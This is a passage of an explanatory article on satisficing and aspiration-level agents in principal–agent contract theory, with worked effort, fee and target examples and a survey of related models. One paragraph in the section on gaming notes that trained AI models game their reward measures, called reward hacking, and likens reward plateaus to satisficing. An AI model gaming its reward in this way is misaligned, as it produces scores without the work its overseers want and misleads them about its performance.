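# Satisficing and aspiration-level agents in principal–agent models

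## What is a satisficing agent, and how does it differ from the agent of standard contract theory?

Contract theory is the part of economics that studies how one party can pay another to act for it when the two want different things and the payer cannot fully observe the work. Economists call the party who sets the pay the principal and the party who acts under it the agent. Shareholders and a manager are one example, and an insurer and a driver are another. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* attributes the problem to a conflict of interests combined with imperfect measurement. Either alone would be manageable. An insurer could cover every loss in full if people took the same care with insurance as without it. Even if they didn't, an insurer that could see each careless act could write a contract that covers true accidents and excludes losses caused by carelessness.

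Most contract theorists assume a maximizing agent, who compares all available actions and takes the one with the highest expected payoff. A satisficing agent examines actions one after another and takes the first that reaches an aspiration level, the lowest payoff the agent accepts as satisfactory. Both the idea and the word, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", come from the social scientist Herbert Simon.

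### The hidden-action model

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) sets out the standard model in its simplest form. The principal first commits to a contract, which lists a payment for each possible outcome. The agent then chooses an action and bears its cost. The principal cannot see this choice, which is why economists speak of hidden action. The outcome depends on both the action and chance. The principal sees the outcome, receives its value and pays the agent what the contract promised. Because an agent who works hard can still get a bad outcome, and one who doesn't can get a good one, the outcome is only imperfect evidence of what the agent did.

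In the running example, the agent has three actions, and the possible outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 7 to the principal. One contract pays the agent 0, 1 and 3 for those outcomes.

| Action | Cost to the agent | Chance of outcomes worth 0, 1, 7 | Expected pay | Agent's expected payoff | Principal's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
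| 3 | 2 | 0, 1/6, 5/6 | 8/3 | 2/3 | 10/3 |

A maximizing agent takes action 2, since 1 is more than 2/3. The principal prefers action 3 and can induce it by paying nothing for the middle outcome (the one that indicates action 2) and 3 for the best one. Actions 2 and 3 are then each worth 1/2 to the agent. Economists conventionally assume that the agent breaks such ties in the principal's favor, so the agent takes action 3 and the principal's expected payoff is 3.5.

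This calculation rests on two conditions. Write T_i for the expected pay from action i and c_i for its cost. The incentive constraint, T_i − c_i ≥ T_k − c_k for every other action k, makes the action the principal wants at least as attractive to the agent as any alternative. The participation constraint, T_i − c_i ≥ u, makes the contract worth accepting, where u is what the agent could get elsewhere. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (2018) sets u to zero, so the agent refuses any contract under which every action has an expected pay below its cost. To find the best contract, the principal works out the cheapest payments that would induce each action, then picks the action that leaves the most after pay.

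The words "every other action" contain the assumption at issue, which is that the agent considers all the available actions. This is reasonable when there are three, but a sales manager has thousands and will never think of many of them. An action that the agent never considers cannot tempt the agent away from the one that the principal wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry, a perfectly rational agent would need complete information about the options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the means to solve what is typically a very complex optimization problem.

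Economists who bring psychology into contract theory have mostly studied departures from the standard agent other than satisficing. *Behavioral Contract Theory* (Kőszegi, 2014) surveys this work and focuses on loss aversion, present bias, dislike of inequality and overconfidence; satisficing is not one of its main topics. A loss-averse agent, for instance, weighs losses more heavily than gains but still picks the best action by that weighting, so the incentive constraint still applies, with a different payoff in it.

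### Simon's alternative

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) saw no evidence that people facing choices of any complexity carry out the computations that classical theory requires. He proposed a procedure that people with ordinary powers of calculation could follow. Milton Friedman had already given the standard reply to such criticism in 1953, that unrealistic assumptions do no harm so long as the predictions are accurate enough.

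Simon's model begins with a cruder payoff, which is 1 for a satisfactory outcome and 0 for an unsatisfactory one. Someone selling a house, for example, may regard $15,000 or more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. Simon himself raised the objection that any sensible seller prefers $25,000 to $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. One of his answers was that offers can arrive one at a time, and the seller may have to accept or refuse each before seeing the next.

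A satisficing agent who examines alternatives in sequence chooses the first satisfactory one, so later alternatives don't affect the choice. This can greatly shorten the search. Simon tried a procedure of this kind on two chess positions and had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each, although a sequence of sixteen moves can be played in about 10²⁴ legal ways.

The drawback is that the choice now depends on the search order, the sequence in which the agent considers the actions. When someone sells a house, the search order is the order in which buyers arrive. For the chess player, Simon admitted, "we have no theory that predicts the order in which alternatives will be examined". An employee working out how to hit a sales target looks much more like the chess player than the house seller.

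Simon also let the aspiration level rise when satisfactory alternatives are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find. A person can hold several levels at once. Someone comparing jobs might want a certain salary, a tolerable climate and pleasant work, and can check each separately without deciding how much salary they would give up for a better climate.

Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research on the subject, reduce Simon's basic model to three steps:

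1. Set an aspiration level.
2. Search until an alternative meets or exceeds that level, and take it.
3. If no alternative does so within a fixed period, change the level by a particular amount and return to step 2.

Used-car dealers price this way, according to a study by Artinger and Gigerenzer that the survey describes. Nearly all the dealers start with a high price, hold it for a fixed time, and then cut it by a preset margin until the car sells. So two almost identical cars can stand on the same lot at different prices because one has been there longer. Simon first used the name "satisficing" in a follow-up article in 1956, where he showed that an organism with very limited mental powers could survive by such a strategy if it suited the organism's surroundings.

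In the three-action example, suppose a satisficing agent faces the contract that pays 0, 1 and 3 and has an aspiration level of 1/2 for the expected payoff. This is a little looser than Simon's rule, which required every possible outcome of an action to be satisfactory. Actions 2 and 3 both meet the aspiration level. An agent who considers action 2 before action 3 takes action 2, as a maximizing agent would. An agent who considers action 3 first takes it, unaware that action 2 would pay slightly more, and the principal gets 10/3 instead of 2. If the aspiration level is zero, an agent who starts with action 1 does nothing. The payments and costs are the same in every case, so a principal who knows only those cannot tell which of these agents to expect.

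### Three ideas that share the name

Later writers applied the word "satisficing" to quite different models, and some used it for any decision procedure that does not optimize. Even among models with an aspiration level, three kinds need to be distinguished, because in two of them the agent still more or less maximizes.

One is a step-shaped utility function, which gives the agent utility 1 from any result at or above the aspiration level and 0 from anything below. The agent maximizes expected utility by choosing the action most likely to reach that level. Artinger and colleagues trace an early version to Karl Borch, who in 1968 modeled a decision maker trying to make bankruptcy as unlikely as possible. In the three-action example, an agent who wants to clear at least 1 after costs would take action 3, because it succeeds with probability 5/6, against 1/2 for action 2. A maximizer of expected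 payoff would choose differently. But the satisficing agent still compares all three actions and picks the best by a given criterion, and a principal can write an ordinary incentive constraint for such an agent by replacing expected payoffs with probabilities of success.

*Utility-Probability Duality* applies this to delegation, where executives give a manager a fixed target. It shows that if the target is suitably chosen, a manager who maximizes the chance of meeting it also picks the gamble with the highest expected utility for the principal. The result depends on the manager comparing all the gambles, so it would not hold for one who stopped at the first gamble with a decent chance of meeting the target.

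Optimal stopping is harder to distinguish from satisficing because the two can produce identical behavior. In McMillan and Rothschild's statement of the classical search problem, a searcher pays a fixed cost k for each random draw from a distribution of opportunities. An optimizing searcher accepts the first draw that reaches a threshold z, set so that the expected gain from one more draw equals its cost: k = E[max(x − z, 0)]. If draws are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and each costs 0.02, the threshold is 0.8. Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) showed that a threshold rule remains optimal when the searcher can choose among sources with different prospects.

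Simon also worked out a case of this in the appendix to his 1955 paper. A seller who knows the probabilities of future offers should set each day's acceptance price equal to the expected sale price from holding out and continuing optimally. Suppose that one offer arrives each day, equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000, and that the seller must accept the last day's offer. That offer averages $15,000, so on the day before, the seller should refuse anything less. The expected sale price as of the second-to-last day is therefore $16,250, which becomes the threshold for the day before that, and so on backward.

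This seller stops at the first offer that meets an aspiration level but is still a maximizing agent, because the seller maximizes when choosing the stopping rule instead of when choosing among offers. If a principal changes the pay, an optimal searcher calculates a new threshold, and the principal can calculate it too. Simon argued that this calculation requires nearly complete knowledge of the probabilities, and that a seller without that knowledge will start with a high aspiration level, watch what offers come in and adjust by feel.

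The third case is a search procedure whose aspiration level is not derived from any such optimization. It is the only one of the three in which the agent maximizes nothing, neither over actions nor over stopping rules. In the strict sense, a "satisficing agent" is one who follows this procedure.

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), however, prove in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* that if the search order and the aspiration level stay fixed, a satisficer's choices are always consistent with maximizing *some* preference. They construct a preference that ranks the satisfactory alternatives first, in the order in which the agent searches them, and the unsatisfactory ones below, in reverse order. The order is reversed because their satisficer chooses the last alternative examined if none is satisfactory. So the agent above who considers action 3, then 2, then 1 behaves like someone who prefers them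 in that order.

This equivalence helps contract theory less than it seems to, because the constructed preference mostly restates the search order. It ranks action 3 above action 2, although action 2 pays the agent better, and it changes whenever a new contract moves an action across the aspiration level. A principal who predicts behavior from pay minus cost will still mispredict what this agent does. The equivalence also depends on modeling choice from sets. *Decisions over Sequences* (2022) models choice from sequences instead, and there satisficing and rational choice are not equivalent; rational choice is a special case of one form of satisficing.

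In the choice experiment in Caplin, Dean and Martin's *Search and Satisficing*, most subjects searched this way, going through the options in sequence and stopping once they reached a satisfactory level. That level and the search order shifted systematically with the decision environment. An optimal searcher's threshold would shift too, so the stopping alone does not show whether the subjects were satisficing or optimizing.

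### Gaming, and the comparison with trained models

Gaming means raising measured performance in ways that do not raise what the principal wants. For example, when a call center pays its staff by the number of calls they close, some learn to hang up on callers with difficult problems, which raises the count without helping customers. Dütting and colleagues describe the same problem with credit scores and exams, where an algorithm "cannot measure without changing what it measures" because people put effort into the features it uses.

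In the three-action example, the agent can slack off but cannot game the contract, because the principal pays for the outcomes it values. Gaming is possible only if the recorded outcome can differ from the real one. We can add a fourth action that costs the agent 1 and makes the record show the best outcome every time, but produces nothing of value. Under the contract that pays 3 for that outcome, faking is worth 2 to the agent, twice as much as the best honest action. A maximizing agent therefore fakes, while a satisficing agent with an aspiration level of 1/2 fakes only if it thinks of faking before both action 2 and action 3.

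Trained AI models also game their measures, which engineers call reward hacking. A model chooses its outputs or actions by a trained rule, called its policy. In the relevant kind of training, a program scores the outputs with a number, the reward, and adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The average reward may climb for a while and then stop rising, which is called a reward plateau. A policy on a plateau looks rather like an agent who has found something good enough and stopped searching. If the similarity extends beyond the shape of the reward curve, the economics of satisficing agents might help predict when a trained model will game its reward.

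## How does a contract work on an agent who stops at good enough?

A contract changes what a satisficing agent does only if it moves some action across the aspiration level. Suppose the agent has a fixed aspiration level A and considers the actions in a fixed order. Write T_i again for the expected pay from action i and c_i for its cost. The agent takes action k if two conditions hold:

- T_k − c_k ≥ A, so the agent stops on reaching k.
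- T_j − c_j < A for every action j that comes earlier in the search order, so the agent does reach k.

Actions that come after k appear in neither condition. The principal can ignore them, however well they would pay the agent.

Together the two conditions imply T_k − c_k > T_j − c_j for each earlier action j. This is the ordinary incentive constraint without the comparisons against later actions. But it isn't enough for k to be worth more than the earlier actions. If an earlier action is worth 3 to the agent and k is worth 5, an agent with an aspiration level of 2 stops before reaching k. The principal has to keep the value of each earlier action below the agent's aspiration level. That depends on the level of pay as well as its slope (how much more the agent receives for a better outcome).

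For a maximizing agent, only the slope of the contract affects the choice of action. Adding the same amount to every payment raises both sides of each incentive constraint equally, so it can only change whether the agent accepts the contract.

### An example with three levels of effort

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. An agent can shirk, work or work hard, at a cost of 0, 2 or 5, and the project succeeds with probability 0.2, 0.6 or 0.9, respectively. The principal pays a bonus for success and may also charge the agent a fee whether or not the project succeeds. Franchisees pay such fees, and a cut in base salary has the same effect for an employee. The satisficing agent wants an expected payoff of at least 1 after costs and fees, and considers the least effort first.

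| Contract | Shirk | Work | Work hard | Maximizing agent | Satisficing agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus 8, no fee | 1.6 | 2.8 | 2.2 | works | shirks |
| Bonus 8, fee 1 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | works | works |
| Bonus 11, fee 1 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 3.9 | works hard | shirks |
| Bonus 12, fee 4.5 | −2.1 | 0.7 | 1.3 | works hard | works hard |

With a bonus of 8 and no fee, shirking is worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. The satisficing agent stops there, although working would be worth 2.8. A fee of 1 lowers all three payoffs by 1, which doesn't change the maximizing agent's choice. But shirking is now worth only 0.6, so the satisficing agent goes on to the next action and works.

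Raising the bonus to 11 makes the maximizing agent work hard, but it backfires with the satisficing agent, for whom a one-in-five chance of 11 makes shirking good enough again. To get the satisficing agent to work hard, the principal has to raise the fee along with the bonus, as in the last row.

If the bonus stays at 8, the satisficing agent works if the fee is above 0.6 and no higher than 1.8. Above 1.8, no action reaches the aspiration level A. Simon's agent would then lower the level. If the level stays fixed, the simplest assumption is that the agent rejects the contract, so A replaces the outside option u in the participation constraint. In *A dynamic principal-agent model* (Bihary, Csóka and colleagues, 2019), a gig worker refuses offers in much the same way, but the worker's threshold depends on past pay.

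The results in the table also depend on the search order. An agent who considers working hard first would work hard for a bonus of 8 with no fee, because 2.2 is satisfactory, while a maximizing agent would put in less effort under the same contract. The first agent would even work hard for a flat salary of 6 with no bonus, under which a maximizing agent shirks. The principal can also change the search order by accident, since an agent who reads a clause forbidding some way of slacking off learns about that option.

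A principal who doesn't know the search order can try to make the wanted action the only satisfactory one. With a bonus of 8 and a fee of 1.5, the payoffs are 0.1, 1.3 and 0.7, so the agent works no matter where the search starts. More generally, if a maximizing agent strictly prefers action k under a contract, the principal can adjust the fee so that k is worth exactly A and every other action is worth less. So if the principal knows the aspiration level and can charge any fee, a satisficing agent is no harder to motivate than a maximizing agent whose outside option is worth A.

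The principal doesn't need to know A exactly, either, because the fee of 1.5 works for any aspiration level above 0.7 and up to 1.3. That range is as wide as the gap between the best action and the second best.

Economists often assume limited liability, which rules out fees because payments can go only from the principal to the agent. Under this assumption, the principal in the example can never get the satisficing agent to work. Let w be the pay for failure and w + b the pay for success. Shirking is unsatisfactory only if w + 0.2b < 1, and working is satisfactory only if w + 0.6b ≥ 3. Together, these conditions require b > 5. But then 0.2b is more than 1, so w would have to be negative. A maximizing agent, by contrast, works for a bonus of 5 under the usual tie-breaking rule.

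Without fees, an agent with a higher aspiration level can be easier to motivate. If the aspiration level is 1.5 instead of 1, for example, a bonus of 6 makes shirking worth 1.2 and working worth 1.6, so the agent works. Raising the aspiration level by 1 has the same effect on the agent's choice of action as charging a fee of 1. A principal who can't charge a fee might therefore try to raise the agent's aspiration level, for instance by setting a target.

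### Delegating with targets

*The principal-agent problem with a satisficing agent* (Haller 1985), published in the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization*, addresses this problem by name. It did not start a large literature, and by March 2025 it had seven citations in EconPapers, an online index of economics research. Other researchers have studied related problems in which the agent either has a level to reach but still compares all the actions, or settles for an action that is nearly the best.

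Targets are the most familiar case. To find the target that leads a manager to choose as the principal would, Abbas and Matheson, in *Utility-Probability Duality*, define a quantity they call the aspiration equivalent. They first scale the principal's utility function U so that it runs from 0 for the worst possible result to 1 for the best. The aspiration equivalent of a project is then the result x̂ that the project exceeds with a probability equal to its expected utility:

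P(X > x̂) = E[U(X)]

A project with an expected utility of 0.9 gets a target, called its aspiration equivalent, that it has a 90% chance of beating. If every project's target is set this way, the project most likely to beat its target also has the highest expected utility.

In their numerical example, a project returns between $0 and $200, with results near $100 the most likely, and the principal is quite risk-averse. The expected utility is about 0.90, which puts the target at roughly $45. That is less than half the average return and well below the certain equivalent of about $77, the sure amount the principal would consider as good as the project. The more risk-averse the principal, the lower the target should be, because a high target encourages the manager to gamble.

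Each project needs its own target, however. Suppose the manager could also choose a project that is almost certain to return about $50. Its expected utility for the same principal is about 0.78, so the principal prefers the riskier project. But if the target were $45 for both, the manager would choose the safe project, which is nearly sure to beat it. The safe project's target should instead be just under $50, which it has a 78% chance of beating.

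A simpler rule, such as setting each target at the project's median result, would give the manager no reason to prefer one project over another, because each has an even chance of beating its own median.

Setting each project's target properly requires someone to work out the project's probabilities first. Abbas and Matheson assume that the principal and the agent agree on these probabilities, or that the principal trusts the agent's estimates. This is a strong assumption when the agent's reward depends on the result, because an agent who understates a project's prospects can often get an easier target.

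The aspiration equivalent is meant for a manager who compares all the projects, but it also gives the principal some protection against one who satisfices. Suppose the manager takes the first project with at least an 80% chance of beating its target. Because that chance equals the project's expected utility, the principal gets an expected utility of at least 0.8, whatever the search order. In the example above, this manager would pass over the safe project and take the risky one.

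All this assumes that the agent knows the probabilities. Ben-Haim, in *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?*, considers agents who have a critical level to reach but don't know how likely each result is. Such an agent chooses the action that allows the largest error in the agent's estimates while still reaching the level. In the effort example with a bonus of 8 and no fee, shirking is satisfactory as long as its true chance of success is at least 0.125, which is 0.075 below the estimate. The margin is 0.225 for working and 0.15 for working hard, so this agent chooses to work rather than shirk or work hard.

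If the agent were twice as unsure about the estimate for working as about the other two, the margin of 0.225 would count for half as much, and the agent would work hard instead. The level of pay matters here too, because a fee of 1 would then reverse the choice again. The margins would shrink to 0.1 for working, which counts as 0.05, and 0.025 for working hard.

Ben-Haim calls this procedure robust satisficing. The agent aims for a result that is good enough, but it examines every action and takes the most robust one, so it maximizes robustness instead of expected payoff. Ben-Haim also proves conditions under which the most robust action is the most likely to reach the critical level, and the agent therefore maximizes its probability of success without knowing any probabilities.

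### Agents who settle for nearly the best

An agent can also choose an action slightly worse than its best one, perhaps because it miscalculated or misread the contract. Contracts designed for a maximizing agent can be fragile to such errors, because they often leave the agent indifferent between the action the principal wants and another action. The contract that earned the principal 3.5 in the previous section did this. If the agent had broken the tie the other way, the principal would have earned 2.5.

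Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses*, let the agent take any action whose expected payoff to them is less than δ below that of their best action. The model doesn't specify which of these actions the agent takes, so the contract is designed for the choice that is worst for the principal. Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1.

They protect the principal by moving the payments some way toward the principal's own rewards. In effect, the agent also gets a share λ of whatever the principal would have kept under the original contract. An action that reduces the principal's original profit therefore costs the agent λ times that reduction. So an agent whose payoff is less than δ below the best available can reduce the principal's original profit by at most δ/λ.

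A larger share limits the damage but gives more of the profit away. Setting λ = √δ balances the two, and guarantees the principal at least

OPT − 2√δ + δ,

where OPT is the most that the principal could earn from an agent who always picks the best action. With OPT = 0.7 and δ = 0.01, the guarantee is 0.51. So a very small amount of slack in the agent's choice can be expensive to insure against. Bacchiocchi and colleagues show that for some problems with many actions, the principal can do hardly any better than this formula.

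The principal's earnings also have an upper limit. The agent can always do nothing, at no cost, which leaves the principal with no profit. To be sure that the agent does something useful, the principal has to make the best action worth at least δ to the agent. The principal can then earn at most the total surplus (the value of the work minus its cost) less δ.

The best robust contract is fairly easy to compute. The principal considers every pair of actions, treating one as the agent's best and the other as the worst for the principal among those nearly as good for the agent. For each pair, the principal finds the best contract by solving a modest number of linear programs. The best of these contracts is the solution. The corresponding problem is, however, hard even to solve approximately in Stackelberg games, a broader class in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds.

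The important difference from satisficing is where the slack starts. Bacchiocchi and colleagues measure it down from the best payoff, so a flat fee changes nothing. In the effort example with a bonus of 8, shirking is worth 1.2 less than working, with or without the fee. An agent with a δ of 1.5 might shirk in both cases. (Their model would not allow the fee anyway, because they assume limited liability.)

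A satisficing agent's slack is the distance between the best payoff and a fixed aspiration level, so it grows as the contract becomes more generous. For example, charging the agent a fee of 1 reduces the slack from 1.8 to 0.8. A robust contract protects the principal against a satisficing agent, whatever order the agent searches in, as long as the aspiration level is less than δ below the best payoff. A principal who offers generous pay would therefore have to plan for a larger δ.

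Laboratory evidence suggests that people don't maximize exactly in these situations. *Bounded Rationality in Principal-Agent Relationships* (2019) compares subjects' behavior with standard agency theory and with logit agent quantal response equilibrium, a model in which people make mistakes but make costly ones less often. Behavior was inconsistent with the standard theory in every treatment and much closer to the predictions of the model with mistakes. Adding social preferences, such as a concern for fairness, didn't improve the explanation. The model with mistakes failed to predict some players' contract offers, which seemed to settle on focal terms.

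This is better evidence for noisy choice than for satisficing. In a logit model, the relative chance of choosing one action over another depends on the difference between their payoffs. A flat fee adds the same amount to both payoffs, so it doesn't affect the choice, just as it doesn't for a maximizing agent. If the agent had an aspiration level, its choices would respond to the fee.

### Workers with a goal

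A particular level of pay can also matter to someone who maximizes. A worker may need a certain sum to start a business or pay for a degree, or may regard a certain sum as proper pay. Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Quérou (2021), in *Goal-oriented agents in a market*, model such workers as ordinary risk-neutral agents who get extra utility k once their pay reaches a trigger z. The worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which is also the probability of success and carries a disutility of ve²/2. The contract consists of a base salary w, a bonus Δ, and a probability p that the principal pays the bonus if the project succeeds.

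A standard worker chooses e = pΔ/v. If the base salary is below the trigger but salary and bonus together reach it, a goal-oriented worker chooses e = p(Δ + k)/v. The goal therefore acts like an extra bonus of k that the principal doesn't pay.

This explains why the principal may pay a bonus only some of the time. Suppose v is 10, the trigger is 4, the goal is worth an extra 2 and there is no base salary. If the principal pays a bonus of 2 after every success, the worker never reaches the trigger, and effort is 0.2. If the principal instead pays 4 after half the successes, chosen by lottery, the average bonus is the same but effort rises to 0.5 × (4 + 2)/10 = 0.3. A standard worker's effort would be 0.2 either way. Macho-Stadler and colleagues find that, in equilibrium, the principal uses a lottery when the trigger is high and pays the bonus after every success when it is lower.

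As with the satisficing agent, the level of pay affects effort here. If the base salary alone reached the trigger, the worker would meet the goal whatever the outcome and work no harder than a standard worker with the same bonus. But raising the base salary while keeping it below the trigger can increase effort, because a smaller bonus is then enough to get the worker to the goal, and the principal can afford to pay it more often. For the satisficing agent who considers the least effort first, a higher base salary only makes shirking more acceptable.

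Goal-oriented workers also get better contracts. In the model there are more workers than principals, but fewer goal-oriented workers than principals, so the principals compete for the goal-oriented ones. The principals with the most profitable projects attract them by offering more than standard workers get, and in equilibrium the extra takes the form of stronger incentives. Macho-Stadler and colleagues note that the incentives are stronger because of this competition, and that the effect would not hold with a single principal and agent.

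The worker in this model still chooses the best of all available effort levels, regardless of search order, so an ordinary incentive constraint applies, with a jump in the payoff at z.

### Buyers with a minimum

In *Satisficing and maximizing consumers in a monopolistic screening model* (Papi, 2013), the principal is a monopolist and the agent is a customer. The monopolist can't observe the customer's type, rather than an action. Some customers maximize expected utility and will pay a higher price for enough extra quality. Others satisfice, which means they have a highest acceptable price and a lowest acceptable quality, and won't go over their price limit however high the quality is.

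Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of quality costs the monopolist 0.2. A maximizing customer values quality q at ln(q + 1) and buys only if that value exceeds the price by at least 0.5. A satisficing customer accepts any product with a price of at most 1.3 and a quality of at least 3.

If all customers were maximizers, the monopolist would sell them quality 4 at a price of 1.11, for a profit of 0.31 each. If all were satisficers, it would sell them the bare minimum quality, 3, at a price of 1.3, for a profit of 0.70 each.

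When both types are in the market, satisficing customers would also buy the product meant for maximizers, because it is cheaper and better than the bare minimum. To prevent this, the monopolist raises the product's quality to 5.05 and its price to just over 1.3. Maximizing customers are as well off as before, but satisficing customers now reject the product as too expensive and buy the bare minimum instead. The monopolist loses about 0.02 on each maximizing customer and gains 0.39 on each satisficing one, so the change is profitable unless more than about 95% of customers are maximizers.

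Papi proves more generally that a satisficing customer gets something better than the minimum only if maximizers are common enough and the product that the monopolist would ideally sell them beats the minimum on both price and quality. Kőszegi describes a literature on exploitative contracts, which mainly aim to profit from agents' mistakes. Papi's monopolist similarly profits from a customer's refusal to make trade-offs.

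Similarly, in the effort example, a principal who knows the aspiration level can use the fee to hold the agent down to that level. Both results require the principal to know what the agent regards as good enough, and Papi leaves open what happens when the monopolist doesn't. The customers in Papi's model also don't search. If one satisfactory product is better than another on both price and quality, they buy the better one, whereas agents following Simon's procedure would buy whichever they found first.

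### Contracts that are themselves good enough

*Satisficing Contracts* (Bolton and Faure-Grimaud, 2009) uses its title phrase in a different sense, for contracts whose negotiation stops early. Thinking through each future transaction takes valuable time, so the two parties may leave some transactions out, even though a court could have enforced terms for them, and agree only on who will decide when the time comes. For example, a software company and a client might settle the price of a first version and give the client the right to decide later which features to add.

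In Bolton and Faure-Grimaud's model, the parties stop deliberating because continuing would take more time, not because they have reached a given aspiration level. This makes the model closer to optimal search than to Simon's procedure. The main question is how much of the contract the parties will write, rather than how to get an agent to choose the right action under a finished contract.

In this model, the right to decide later is valuable in itself. A party who holds it can put off the thinking, and so has less reason to prolong negotiations over the initial contract. When the parties' interests differ, however, they tend to settle more of the disputed points at the start. They may use detailed terms for different contingencies or coarser terms that cover many at once. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud find that the resulting contracts tend to be too complete, in that the parties would jointly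 do better if they deliberated less before signing.

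## What happens when the aspiration level moves with experience?

Simon expected an agent's aspiration level to change with experience. Agents may come to demand good pay once they are used to it, or settle for very little after a run of bad luck. A contract with a fee set to suit the agent's aspiration level in one period can therefore stop working in the next, even if the payments and costs stay the same.

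### The updating rule

The standard rule makes the new aspiration level a weighted average of the old level and the latest payoff:

A_new = m × A_old + (1 − m) × π

Here π is the payoff the agent just received, and m is a number from 0 to 1 that *Aspiration Adaptation in the Ultimatum Minigame* (Napel, 2002) calls the agent's persistence. The aspiration level never changes if m is 1, and equals the last payoff if m is 0.

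In the effort example, with a bonus of 8 and a fee of 1, shirking, working and working hard are worth 0.6, 1.8 and 1.2 to the agent. The agent starts with an aspiration level of 1 and considers the least effort first, so the agent rejects shirking and works. Suppose m is 1/2. If the project succeeds, the agent nets 8 − 1 − 2 = 5 and the aspiration level rises to 3, which is more than any action is worth. If the project fails, the agent nets −3 and the level drops to −1, which makes shirking good enough.

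Suppose that an agent with no satisfactory action refuses the contract for one period and gets 0. After a success, the aspiration level is 3 and no action is satisfactory, so the agent refuses the contract, the level falls to 1.5, and the agent works again. After a failure, the agent shirks. A shirker's project usually fails too, but this costs the agent only the fee and leaves the level near −1, so the agent keeps shirking until a lucky success worth 7 raises the level to about 3. In the long run, the agent works in a quarter of the periods, shirks in half and refuses the contract in a quarter. With a fixed aspiration level of 1, the same agent would always work.

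Slower updating makes the agent steadier. If the latest payoff had a weight of only 1/20, a success would raise the level from 1 to 1.2 and a failure would lower it to 0.8, and the agent would keep working either way. Shirking would become acceptable only after three failures in a row.

When the aspiration level adapts, the principal also has less control over a satisficing agent through the level of pay. A permanent fee of f lowers every payoff under the contract by f. If the agent keeps accepting the contract, after n periods its aspiration level is f(1 − mⁿ) lower than it would have been without the fee. With equal weights (m = 1/2), half the fee's effect has gone after one period and about 94% after four. The agent then judges the actions much as it did before the fee. To maintain the effect, the principal would have to keep raising the fee, and an agent with no lower limit on its aspirations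 could end up paying to work.

In their 1963 book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*, Richard Cyert and James March described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others, with separate goals for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. They added the results of comparable firms to the rule, so the new aspiration level for each goal depends on those results as well as the old level and the firm's own latest result.

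The same rule can apply to a worker who also considers colleagues' payoffs. Suppose the agent in the effort example puts a weight of 1/2 on its old aspiration level, 1/4 on its own payoff and 1/4 on its colleagues' average payoff of 1.8. A success now raises the aspiration level from 1 to 2.2 instead of 3, and a failure lowers it to 0.2 instead of −1. The level moves less, but the agent still refuses the contract after a success and shirks after a failure.

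How fast an aspiration level should move depends on how quickly experience becomes informative. In the survey by Artinger and colleagues, used-car dealers cut prices sooner if they work in densely populated areas with many competitors. A car that hasn't sold quickly there is probably too expensive. In one classic problem, an aspiration level learned from experience is optimal. An employer sees candidates one at a time, can't call any of them back and wants to maximize the chance of hiring the best one. The employer should pass over about the first 37% and then hire the first candidate who is better than all of those.

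### Where an adaptive agent settles

So far the agent has known the expected payoff of each action, but most learning models assume it knows less. The agent tries an action, observes the payoff, and repeats the action if the payoff reached the aspiration level. Otherwise, it may switch to another action.

This changes the effort example even with a fixed aspiration level of 1. After costs and the fee, a success is worth 7 to an agent who shirks, 5 to one who works and 2 to one who works hard. A failure is worth −1, −3 or −6 respectively, so only successes are satisfactory. If the agent switches after each failure, choosing either of the other two actions with equal probability, an average spell of shirking lasts 1.25 periods, a spell of working 2.5 and a spell of hard work 10. The agent therefore works hard about 73% of the time, although ordinary work has a higher expected payoff. Raising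 the bonus would not change the agent's behavior, because it responds to how often an action succeeds and ignores how far the payoff exceeds the aspiration level.

An agent who follows this rule can settle permanently only on an action whose payoff never falls below the aspiration level. If only the best action meets this condition, the agent eventually finds it and stays. If even the best action sometimes falls short, the agent keeps leaving it. Bendor, Kumar and Siegel (2009), in *Satisficing: A 'Pretty Good' Heuristic*, likewise find that satisficing can lead to optimal long-run behavior in one class of problems, while in all others it leads to behavior that is "sensible but not optimal". They also derive how often the agent ends up using each option in certain bandit problems, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs.

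A moving aspiration level helps in one respect. An agent whose level is too high is dissatisfied with every action, including the best one, and a level that falls with experience corrects this. *Naive Reinforcement Learning with Endogenous Aspirations* (Börgers and Sarin, 2000) shows this in a model where the agent becomes more likely to repeat an action if its payoff is above the aspiration level, and less likely if it is below.

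They also show that moving aspirations cause a lasting error known as probability matching. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, someone who matches probabilities bets on heads 70% of the time and on tails the other 30%. This wins 58% of the bets, while always betting on heads would win 70%. In the learning model, the best action still sometimes pays less than the agent aspires to, and each time this happens, the agent becomes slightly more likely to choose other actions.

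To learn to maximize expected payoff in a bandit problem, an agent needs a more sophisticated rule for adjusting its aspiration level. *Case-Based Optimization* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1996) describes one that achieves this by being both realistic and ambitious. The rule is realistic because it almost always moves the level toward the best average payoff that any action has produced so far. It is ambitious because it occasionally sets the level above that average, and never stops doing so. When the level is that high, every action looks unsatisfactory, so the agent keeps trying all of them. The realistic adjustments then bring the level back down to what the best action can deliver.

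A principal could then use the ordinary incentive constraint, at least if the contract stays the same long enough for the agent to learn. But the agent has to track the average payoff of each action, which is much more than Simon's house seller had to do. A satisficing agent seems to need more bookkeeping the more closely its long-run behavior matches a maximizing agent's.

### When both sides adapt

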